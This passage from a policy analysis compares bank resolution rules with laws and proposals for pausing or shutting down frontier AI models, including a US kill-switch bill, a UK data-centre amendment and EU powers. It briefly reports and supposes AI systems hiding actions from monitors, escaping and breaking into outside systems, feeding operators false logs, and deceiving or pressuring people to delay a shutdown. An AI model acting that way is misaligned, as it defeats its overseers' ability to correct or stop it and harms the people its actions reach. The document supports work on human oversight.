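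**Graduated measures.** The department must consider requiring milder steps for when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. These steps closely resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), says the bill would "establish" a graduated framework, but under the bill the department could consider the framework and decide against it. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but no company has to find out which hospitals or power grids rely on its model.

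**What counts as an incident.** There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

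Only unintended behaviour has to cause deaths or damage before it counts, so the government could act on the other three before anyone was hurt.

**Orders.** If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company must then notify users as far as practicable, confirm that it has complied, and preserve the model's weights and operating records, so it could not respond to an order by deleting a dangerous model. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

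In an invented case, a company reports an incident on the last permitted day and the Secretary orders a shutdown the next day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company learns that its model has been hiding actions from a monitor |
| 15 | Last day to report the incident |
| 16 | The Secretary orders a shutdown, and the company must comply as soon as practicable |
| 18 | Last day to ask the Secretary to reconsider, while the order stays in force |
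| 23 | Last day for the Secretary to answer, with silence counting as a refusal |
| 76 | Last day to ask a federal appeals court to review the order |

The order could come quickly once the government knew about the incident, but the company would have up to 15 days to report it. An EU bank has two business days to tell its supervisor that it has breached a recovery indicator. OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect the escape in September 2026, so a deadline much shorter than 15 days looks feasible, at least for a brief first notice.

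A company that breaks the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged about $36 million a day, so even the higher fine might not deter a large developer from defying an order for a few weeks. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill might not have applied to the incidents that its sponsors cite. It excludes events during structured testing, and the break-in began in a security test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) pointed this out and added that the model was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others. A court might decide that a test ends when the model leaves the test environment, but a clearer definition would avoid the argument. The sponsors also mention the government's June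 order against Claude Fable 5, which concerned a jailbreak. A jailbreak does not obviously fit any of the four kinds of incident.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

### A British power to shut down data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. Ministers could have used the power if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks and the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale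 disruption of essential services.

The amendment would require more preparation than the American bill. Data centres used for AI would need equipment for carrying out a shutdown, a secure channel for receiving the order and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials used separate powers to enforce the requirements, for example by closing premises, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

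However, data-centre operators would make the preparations, and they may know little about who depends on the models in their buildings. Turning off a whole data centre could also stop unrelated services, such as a hospital's records system. The minister's powers would not cover British users of a model that runs abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British firms should also rely less on foreign technology.

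The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June 2026. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not added them.

### What existing laws require

Some developers already have a legal duty to write safety plans, though these have a different purpose from shutdown plans. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finalised in July 2025. Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office, and agrees to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable.

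California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. No official has to approve the framework, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which closed Signature Bank in 2023.

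These laws build on safety policies that developers were already publishing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first compared the policies in August 2024 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy set capability thresholds and committed the developer to testing its models and securing their weights. These measures are meant to prevent a disaster, and a developer could carry them all out without deciding how a hospital using its model would move to another, or who would guard the weights if the company closed.

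### What developers have proposed and rehearsed

Developers have also suggested forms of federal oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee frontier AI. Pre-release tests could reveal that a model was dangerous, but they would not show whether its developer could withdraw it safely once millions of people depended on it.

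Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They consider a cyberattack most likely, perhaps one that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of the planning concerns the political reaction, and the planners focus mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. The executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after such an event. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

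Curi does not report that anyone practised shutting a model down or moving its users elsewhere. The companies may well have done so privately, since OpenAI has built a system for halting its research jobs. But an exercise about public anger would not prepare a hospital for losing its prescription checker. The FDIC's exercise on Signature Bank was similarly limited because it was only a discussion.

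Guidelight AI Standards, which studies frontier safety practices, found that few leading developers had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control (SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026)). A company may have good reasons for secrecy, because attackers could study a published plan, and so could a model trained on it. Banks deal with a similar problem by publishing part of a living will and giving regulators the rest in confidence. AI developers could do the same if a regulator were responsible for reading the confidential part.

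### An off switch or a reviewed plan

The table compares these arrangements with US living wills. "None" means that the proposal or law does not specifically require it.

| | Ability to stop | Written plan | Outside review | Test of credibility | Rehearsal | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US living wills | None | For orderly failure | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Whether the plan is credible and would allow an orderly resolution | Tests of some capabilities | Growth limits, then forced sales |
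| Mehta | Implied by the plan | For retirement and emergency shutdown | None for the plans | None | Exercises on incidents | None in the pilot |
| Wills | None | None | Continuous supervision | Supervisor's judgement | None | Up to loss of licence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required | None | Audit after an order | None | None | Up to $20 million a day |
| UK amendment | Required of data centres | None | None before an emergency | None | Regular exercises | Criminal offence |
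| EU code of practice | Commitment to withdraw a model if necessary | Safety framework | AI Office receives it | None for shutdown | None | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | Safety framework | No prior approval | None for shutdown | None | Civil penalties |
| Industry standards body | None proposed | None proposed | Tests of models before release | None for shutdown | None proposed | Undecided |
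| Developers' exercises | None | None published | None reported | None | Discussion of scenarios | None |

The American bill and the British amendment require an ability to stop, while the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a written framework. None of them requires a shutdown plan that an outsider has judged workable. Only Mehta proposes a plan specifically for shutdown, but Mehta does not say who would judge it.

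A developer that can turn its model off in 35 seconds could satisfy the American bill's basic requirement even if a hospital needs ten days to replace the model and has no substitute in the meantime. Under SB 53, a developer could publish a clear framework for responding to incidents without ever checking that its off switch works.

A law could require an AI developer to write a shutdown plan and a supervisor to choose part of it to test. The supervisor might ask the developer to move one group of customers to a backup within a day, then check how many of them lost service. US regulators used a similar test to find faults in Citigroup's resolution plan.

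### Cost, false assurance and abuse by the state

The cost of heavy paperwork could drive smaller developers out of the market, which would help the largest ones. Mehta would therefore match requirements to a developer's capabilities and footprint, and give grants to academic and non-profit developers. The American bill's thresholds already exclude small companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers able to shut down their systems will win more customers. He compares this ability to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. His argument is plausible for customers in high-risk industries, but he offers no evidence that the extra sales would cover the cost.

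Keeping an off switch and a list of critical users would cost much less than maintaining a plan thousands of pages long. The FDIC is now trying to limit its own requirements to information it could use when a bank fails. An AI law could likewise start with a short list of requirements and add to it only when an exercise showed that something was missing.

A reviewed plan might reassure the public without making a shutdown work. Mehta acknowledges that bank-style scores and ratios could give AI regulation an appearance of rigour, and lists several ways the comparison with banks fails. Mehta responds by treating the scores as rough measurements that pilot exercises could correct or prove wrong.

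That reply works only if failed exercises have consequences. The existing documents are a poor foundation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve developers' frameworks and gave them all poor scores, and laws now use such frameworks as a point of reference. Credit Suisse's emergency plan had a good rating, but the authorities still chose a takeover. An off switch can also give false assurance, because the American bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency.

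Companies might also manipulate the scores. Banks that estimate their own risks have an incentive to choose favorable assumptions, so international rules limit how low the estimates can go. If a standard formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives €60 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion. Mehta suggests similar standard tables for AI and would have developers publish both their own score and the standard one. This would help measure risk, but a supervisor would still have to watch a shutdown drill to know whether the plan worked.

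**Abuse by the state.** A government could use safety reports to watch companies for other purposes, demand secret access to models, or punish a developer it disliked. Mehta calls this a serious limitation of any system with a central coordinator, and proposes several protections:

- legal limits on how officials may use the reports, with penalties for misuse
- no collection of model weights or users' data
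- an oversight board that includes developers and civil society
- review by the courts
- an expiry date, so that legislators have to renew the system

The order against Claude Fable 5 suggests that such protections matter, because it took effect at once and included no details that outsiders could check. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on that by defining the grounds for an order and requiring a proportionate response and notice to Congress. But the company would have to preserve the model's operating records, which could include users' conversations, and the bill sets no specific limit on what officials may do with records they obtain. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which would protect their secrets but make misuse harder to discover.

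The appeal process is also weak. The company may ask the official who issued the order to reconsider, or ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A developer could lose most of its customers before a judge ruled in its favour. Keeping the model off during an appeal is reasonable, because a dangerous system could do great harm. A court deadline of a few days would keep that protection while reducing the damage from a mistaken or vindictive order. Who should hold a shutdown power is also disputed. The bill gives the decision to one Secretary, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must agree before they can impose sanctions over a living will.

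## Who may order a pause or a wind-down

When a bank is failing, authority over it passes from its board to its supervisor and then to a resolution authority, and the law specifies what each must establish before acting. At an AI developer, executives make nearly all the comparable decisions. The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market. No US statute specifies who may stop a dangerous model, although the US government forced a withdrawal through export controls in June 2026.

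### Three decisions about a failing bank

A bank's management and board decide whether to use the recovery plan. If they do too little, the supervisor can use early intervention powers to order measures the board has declined to take. Under EU law, the supervisor can require managers to carry out parts of the recovery plan or change the bank's strategy. It can also remove managers or appoint a temporary administrator. The shareholders still own the bank during early intervention. The third decision is whether to put the bank into resolution, in which the state takes control.

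EU supervisors have rarely used early intervention. *Regulation (EU) 2026/808 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes this to unclear triggers and an overlap with ordinary supervisory powers. It simplifies the conditions for intervening and lets the ECB consider qualitative evidence, such as risks from a bank's computer systems, as well as financial ratios. The ECB will also be able to ask a bank with a weak business model for a plan to close voluntarily, but the bank will decide whether to carry it out. Most of these changes apply only from 11 May 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

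### "Failing or likely to fail"

The test for resolution in the banking union is in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). It has three conditions:

1. The bank is failing or likely to fail.
2. No private solution or supervisory measure has a reasonable prospect of preventing the failure in time.
3. Resolution is necessary in the public interest, because an ordinary insolvency would not protect critical functions, depositors and public money as well.

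A bank meets the first condition if it has broken the requirements of its licence badly enough to lose it (for example, by losing most of its capital), if its assets are worth less than its debts, if it can't pay its debts on time, or if it needs extraordinary public support, with some exceptions for solvent banks. It also meets the condition if any of the first three will be true in the near future, so authorities can act before the bank has run out of money.

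The ECB normally decides whether a bank is failing, after consulting the SRB. If the SRB thinks the ECB is too slow, it can notify the ECB that it intends to make the assessment itself, and may do so if the ECB does not act within three days. This is useful because a supervisor that has overseen a bank for years may be reluctant to declare that the bank is failing.

The SRB judges the second condition in close cooperation with the ECB, then adopts a resolution scheme. The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have 24 hours to object. If the SRB sent its scheme at 8 p.m. on a Friday, the Commission would have until 8 a.m. on Saturday to ask the Council to object on public-interest grounds. If neither objected, the scheme could take effect at 8 p.m. on Saturday. If the Commission objected to a discretionary part of the scheme just before that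 deadline, the SRB would have until 4 a.m. on Sunday to revise it. If the Council decided that resolution was not in the public interest, the bank would be wound up in an orderly way under national law.

The procedure can be faster still. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared the Spanish bank Banco Popular failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash. By the next morning the SRB had sold it to Santander for €1.

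### The votes under Title II

US law requires more people to agree. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, two-thirds of the serving members of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend a takeover. If every seat is filled, that means at least five of seven votes at the Federal Reserve and four of five at the FDIC. For a securities broker, the SEC votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve.

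The recommendation must explain why bankruptcy is unsuitable and how likely a private rescue is. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, then has to find, among other things, that:

- the company is in default or in danger of default
- its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability
- no viable private alternative could prevent the default
- a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm

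If the company's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If the board refuses, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to ask a federal court in Washington for permission. The hearing is secret because news of the petition could start a run, and anyone who recklessly discloses it faces up to five years in prison. The judge considers only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically. The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the takeover during the appeal.

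A decision that requires several bodies to agree can still be made quickly. Similar votes for the systemic risk exception took one afternoon in March 2023. But the procedure gives the company little chance to stop a mistaken takeover, because the FDIC may have sold much of the business by the time the company wins an appeal.

### Why authority passes to the state, and why people wait

The state takes over mainly because shareholders of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose. Suppose a bank has €2 billion of equity. Its managers can sell a business now and preserve that equity, or wait. Waiting has a 40% chance of gaining €5 billion and a 60% chance of losing €10 billion.

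shareholders' expected stake after waiting = 0.4 × €7 billion = €2.8 billion

creditors' expected loss = 0.6 × €8 billion = €4.8 billion

Waiting gains the shareholders €0.8 billion but costs everyone combined €4 billion. The managers have a further reason to wait, since Title II requires the FDIC to dismiss those responsible for the company's condition. Many also believe the bank will recover.

Officials have different reasons to delay. If they seize a bank early, its owners will argue that it would have survived, and nobody can prove them wrong. Waiting draws no complaints if the bank recovers. Officials may also fear that resolution will spread panic, as the Swiss authorities did in 2023. According to the EU's 2026 regulation, authorities seldom use the resolution framework and usually deal with failing small and medium-sized banks through national measures, some of which still use taxpayers'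 money.

Clear authority doesn't guarantee action either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting dangerous systems, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, passengers walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and he died ten days later. When many people have the power to stop something, each may expect somebody else to use it.

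### Who decides inside an AI developer

Developers' policies name many people and committees, but most have only the right to give advice or receive information. Few can stop a model against the chief executive's wishes.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide together whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer also approved training and release decisions under the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the job in 2024, so the officer was senior enough to be heard but not independent of the company. Since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the decision to stop has depended more on its leaders' judgement, as with the November delay.

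The board of directors can replace the chief executive. Under the 2024 policy, it also had to approve changes to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's main power is to appoint directors, and Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. They could therefore install a board that favoured a pause, but they could not order one themselves. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

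**OpenAI.** Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. The leadership can reject the recommendation or act without one. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, because the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring let it require further safeguards and even halt a release. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. Its power explicitly covers releases, but a model can also be dangerous during training or internal use, as OpenAI's incidents in 2026 showed.

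Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies, including safety councils. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these bodies could overrule the company's executives.

A right to be consulted can still matter, because an executive who ignores a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But it works only if the decision-maker is willing to listen.

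### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even a legal power to decide can fail. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision. The board's authority was clear, since it controlled the commercial company and investors had no vote.

The board gave little further explanation and had not secured the support of staff or investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did, and offered Altman and the employees jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI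 at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The dispute was about trust in a chief executive, and the directors had not ordered a pause. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their authority and that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Staff might react differently to a pause. Some who signed the 2026 open letter on controlling the pace of AI might support a board that stopped work for a reason they understood.

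The episode still shows that a board would need evidence it could share with staff, an executive ready to take over, and enough money to pay employees during the stoppage before it ordered a stop that managers opposed. A resolution authority is in a stronger position because the law gives it control of the bank's assets. Employees who leave can make its work much harder, but they can't return the bank to its former managers.

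### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction limits who can obtain the model. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also applies to customers who already have the model, but it is largely impossible to carry out once they have downloaded the weights.

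The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the maximum would be about $390 million. The developer can defend itself before the Commission acts and challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Article 93 sets a loose legal test for such a serious power. The Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk before demanding new safeguards, but a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. This lets officials act quickly on an unfamiliar danger, but gives developers less warning of what would justify a recall than the failing-or-likely-to-fail test gives banks.

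The Act also generally does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the EU market. The Commission could end European users' access to GPT-6 Astra, but it has no clear power to stop an American company from training the model's successor.

### The case for a trigger outside the company

The US government has intervened in AI deployments without a law designed for the purpose. Perez notes that an executive order signed in early June 2026 recognised the risks of frontier AI but did not specify who could halt a deployment. A week later the Commerce Department issued its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the use of export-control law plausible but the facts unclear. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request,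 under voluntary agreements. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may therefore comply even when officials have no clear authority to give it orders.

The position was still confused in October. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump had endorsed voluntary self-regulation by the companies. Weeks later, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, a White House task force said that reporting and remedying such incidents was "not optional".

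In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who should use the switch, what it should shut off, and when using it is justified.

The argument for letting someone outside the company order a pause or wind-down is much the same as for banks. A developer earns revenue from keeping a model online, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lieu adds that the June order forced officials to invent a procedure during an emergency, with no set risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

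Officials could misuse this power for political ends. A commentary in War on the Rocks accepts the need for a government process but argues that it should be better insulated from political pressure and applied equally to every developer whose model raises comparable concerns. One way to insulate the process is to require votes from two separate bodies and a ruling within 24 hours, as Title II does. For an AI model, one official might be allowed to order a stop of a few days, and a panel or judge would decide whether to extend it. A short stop could reasonably rest on weaker evidence than the seizure of a bank because it is easier to reverse.

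The trigger's effect depends on who controls the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes an invented case in which a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer can't turn the agent off, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. The government would have to go to the data centre's operator, probably through a court, or to the companies that connect the data centre to the internet. Cutting off the electricity is a poor last resort, because in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

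Colgan and colleagues also point out that a capable system could delay a shutdown by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order it. This strengthens the case for letting someone outside the company order the shutdown, but only if they have their own evidence, because a supervisor who sees the same falsified logs as the company will make the same mistake.

Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, the coding indicated that nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element in economic and informational harms was mostly someone with the legal authority to order it. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical. So a law naming a decision-maker would help with many harms, but would do less about agents unless it also required a working means of stopping them. Perez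 also examined forty AI laws and other governance documents. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained when a system could restart.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

Outside evaluators who work within a developer could supply some of that independent evidence. Amodei proposed this in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. In October Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

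These evaluators can check whether a model has reached a threshold and whether managers have described the evidence fairly. They can object while a decision is still open and publish their disagreement if managers ignore them, but they can't stop a training run, block a release or order a withdrawal. Their access depends on agreements with the companies they assess, which could make them cautious about criticizing those companies.

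A bank examiner can't close a bank either, but works for an agency that can issue orders. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore holds for access but not for authority. Perez proposes giving evaluators and public authorities an enforceable right to the evidence needed for a stop. A company could then not end their access when they became inconvenient, but somebody else would still have to decide whether to order the stop.

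The table sets out who holds each power, or would hold it under the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Decision | Holder | Evidence required | Deadline | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | | | | |
| Use the recovery plan | Management and board | Breach of an indicator, or their own judgement | Set in the bank's plan | Supervisor reviews the reasons |
| Early intervention, EU | ECB for the banks it supervises | Actual or likely breach of requirements | None fixed | EU courts |
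| Resolution, EU | ECB and SRB, subject to objection | Failing or likely to fail, no alternative, public interest | 24 hours for objections | EU courts |
| Takeover under Title II | Federal Reserve, FDIC and Treasury Secretary | Default or danger of it, serious harm to stability, no private alternative | 24 hours for the court, if the board refuses | Within 30 days, without suspension |
| **AI developers** | | | | |
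| Pause training | Company executives | Company policy and their judgement | None | No outside appeal |
| Block a release at OpenAI | Leadership, or the Safety and Security Committee | Company's safety assessments | None published | No outside appeal |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model, EU | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | None fixed | EU courts |
| US order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | National-security grounds, not published in detail | Immediate | Government lifted it after 18 days |
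| Shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident | As soon as practicable | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |

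## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers fails

Banks and AI developers have similar reasons to write flattering plans and to act on them too late. But an AI developer may have to stop a dangerous product while the company is financially healthy, and nobody can yet measure that danger the way accountants measure a bank's capital. Most of the differences change what an AI plan should contain. Competition also weakens the case for planning a long pause by one company. Because a copied model cannot be recalled, there is a stronger case for planning before release.

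### What the cases have in common

| Shared feature | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The company with most to lose writes the plan | Recovery plans and US living wills | Safety frameworks |
| Outsiders depend on the company for facts | Citigroup's estimates of the cash it would need | OpenAI's account of its models' escapes |
| Managers resist costly steps | Credit Suisse refused to sell parts of its wealth business | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
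| Other people bear much of the harm | Firms that could not pay staff when Silicon Valley Bank failed | Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into |

The evidence on whether AI developers are reluctant to stop work is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 without being ordered to, whereas Credit Suisse's supervisor says the bank had to be asked several times. But outsiders may not know about cases where managers considered stopping and carried on, so the record can't show that developers are less reluctant than banks.

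Mehta, whose proposal borrows from the bank rules, lists four limits of the comparison. There are no accounts from which to audit a model's capability, no market continually reprices a developer's risk, AI advances much faster than a credit cycle, and no lender of last resort can help if a dangerous system spreads. These limits all concern how a supervisor would detect or respond to trouble. The list omits some differences that matter more for a shutdown plan, such as whether the service should continue at all.

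### A dangerous product at a solvent company

Authorities put a bank into resolution because it can't pay its debts or soon won't be able to. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because of a break-in and a worrying test result, neither of which involved money. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources towards safety at the same time, whereas a bank seldom has resources to spare during a run.

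A solvent developer can afford to stop carefully. It can keep its staff, help customers move and pay for an investigation. But an outsider will find it harder to make a solvent developer stop than a failed bank. When a bank has lost all its equity, its shareholders have little left for the state to take. If a regulator orders a developer worth $800 billion to withdraw its main product, and the company's value halves, its shareholders lose $400 billion. They can argue that the order caused the whole loss, which gives them a strong reason to fight it in court.

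The power to seize and sell a whole company is a poor precedent for most AI emergencies. The case for a plan still holds, but the plan's trigger should be evidence about the model, and the order should cover only the dangerous work. The developer needs a separate trigger for insolvency, which a long withdrawal could itself cause by cutting off revenue while computing bills continued.

### No accounts and no agreed measure

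A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an error in one figure usually shows up in another. Mehta points out that no such identity holds for a model's capability. Counterparties also charge a bank more when it looks risky. Anthropic now has a share price, but it reflects expected profits, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares.

The most concrete candidate for a shared measure is perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed and which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that publishing the company's figures would show competitors where it stood, but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

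Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it that a complete scheme would have to address. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, so limiting it could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

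One estimate suggests that models held at such a limit would still improve about half as fast as the best models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that their scores on a capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to closed models, whose developers might respond to a limit by improving their other methods.

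Measures of safety testing have a similar problem. Mehta would count the hours that experts spend trying to break a model, and weight them by the experts' independence and access:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Suppose two fully independent teams test a model. One spends 1,000 hours prompting it, which has an access weight of 0.2, so its work counts as 200 hours. The other spends 300 hours with full access to the model's internals, which has a weight of 1, so its work counts as 300 hours. If the weight for prompting were 0.4, the first team's work would count as 400 hours, more than the second team's. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, so a regulator could not yet base a penalty on the result.

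The lack of an agreed measure of a model's danger is a serious objection to AI rules that imitate capital ratios. It is a weaker objection to shutdown plans, because a supervisor can test much of a plan without such a measure, by timing a shutdown, counting the customers who lose service and checking who holds copies of the weights. Agreed measures also do not guarantee safety, as Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until it collapsed.

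The decision to stop would still be open to dispute. Lifland thinks such disputes are practically unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but still wants the government to have the power to block models. The alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

### No lender after the event

When depositors ran in March 2023, the Federal Reserve and the Swiss National Bank could lend against assets or a government guarantee. The loans gave officials time to arrange something else, though they didn't make the failed banks sound. Mehta notes that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. If thieves have copied a model's weights, no authority can get every copy back, however much money it has.

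A shutdown may no longer work once a model's weights have escaped or been released, which strengthens the case for preparing early and changes what to prepare. For a closed model, the plan should focus mainly on protecting the weights and detecting an escape quickly enough for a shutdown to work. For an open model, the decision to release the weights deserves the scrutiny that a bank supervisor would give to a resolution plan.

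Officials sometimes set bank plans aside because they can arrange a rescue instead. The Swiss authorities, for example, could choose a takeover partly because the state could support it with credit and guarantees. Officials facing a copied model could not arrange a rescue, so they would have one less reason to set the plan aside, although they could still persuade themselves that the danger was exaggerated.

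### A service that may have to end

A bank resolution succeeds if customers can still use the bank on Monday morning. Success is harder to judge in an AI shutdown, because the developer can fail either by cutting off a hospital that has no substitute for the model or by leaving a dangerous model running to keep the hospital supplied.

An AI plan therefore needs one procedure for urgent faults and another for those that can wait. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) suits the second. Officials may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before they ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding. A developer could use the dialogue to agree a timetable for moving critical users.

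Regulators developed bank resolution methods to preserve services that the public wants to keep. When an AI model has a fault that requires immediate shutdown, those methods can't justify keeping it on, so some AI plans can't share the main goal of a bank resolution plan. Much of the preparation is still useful, such as identifying who needs a fallback.

### Models that help to run the company

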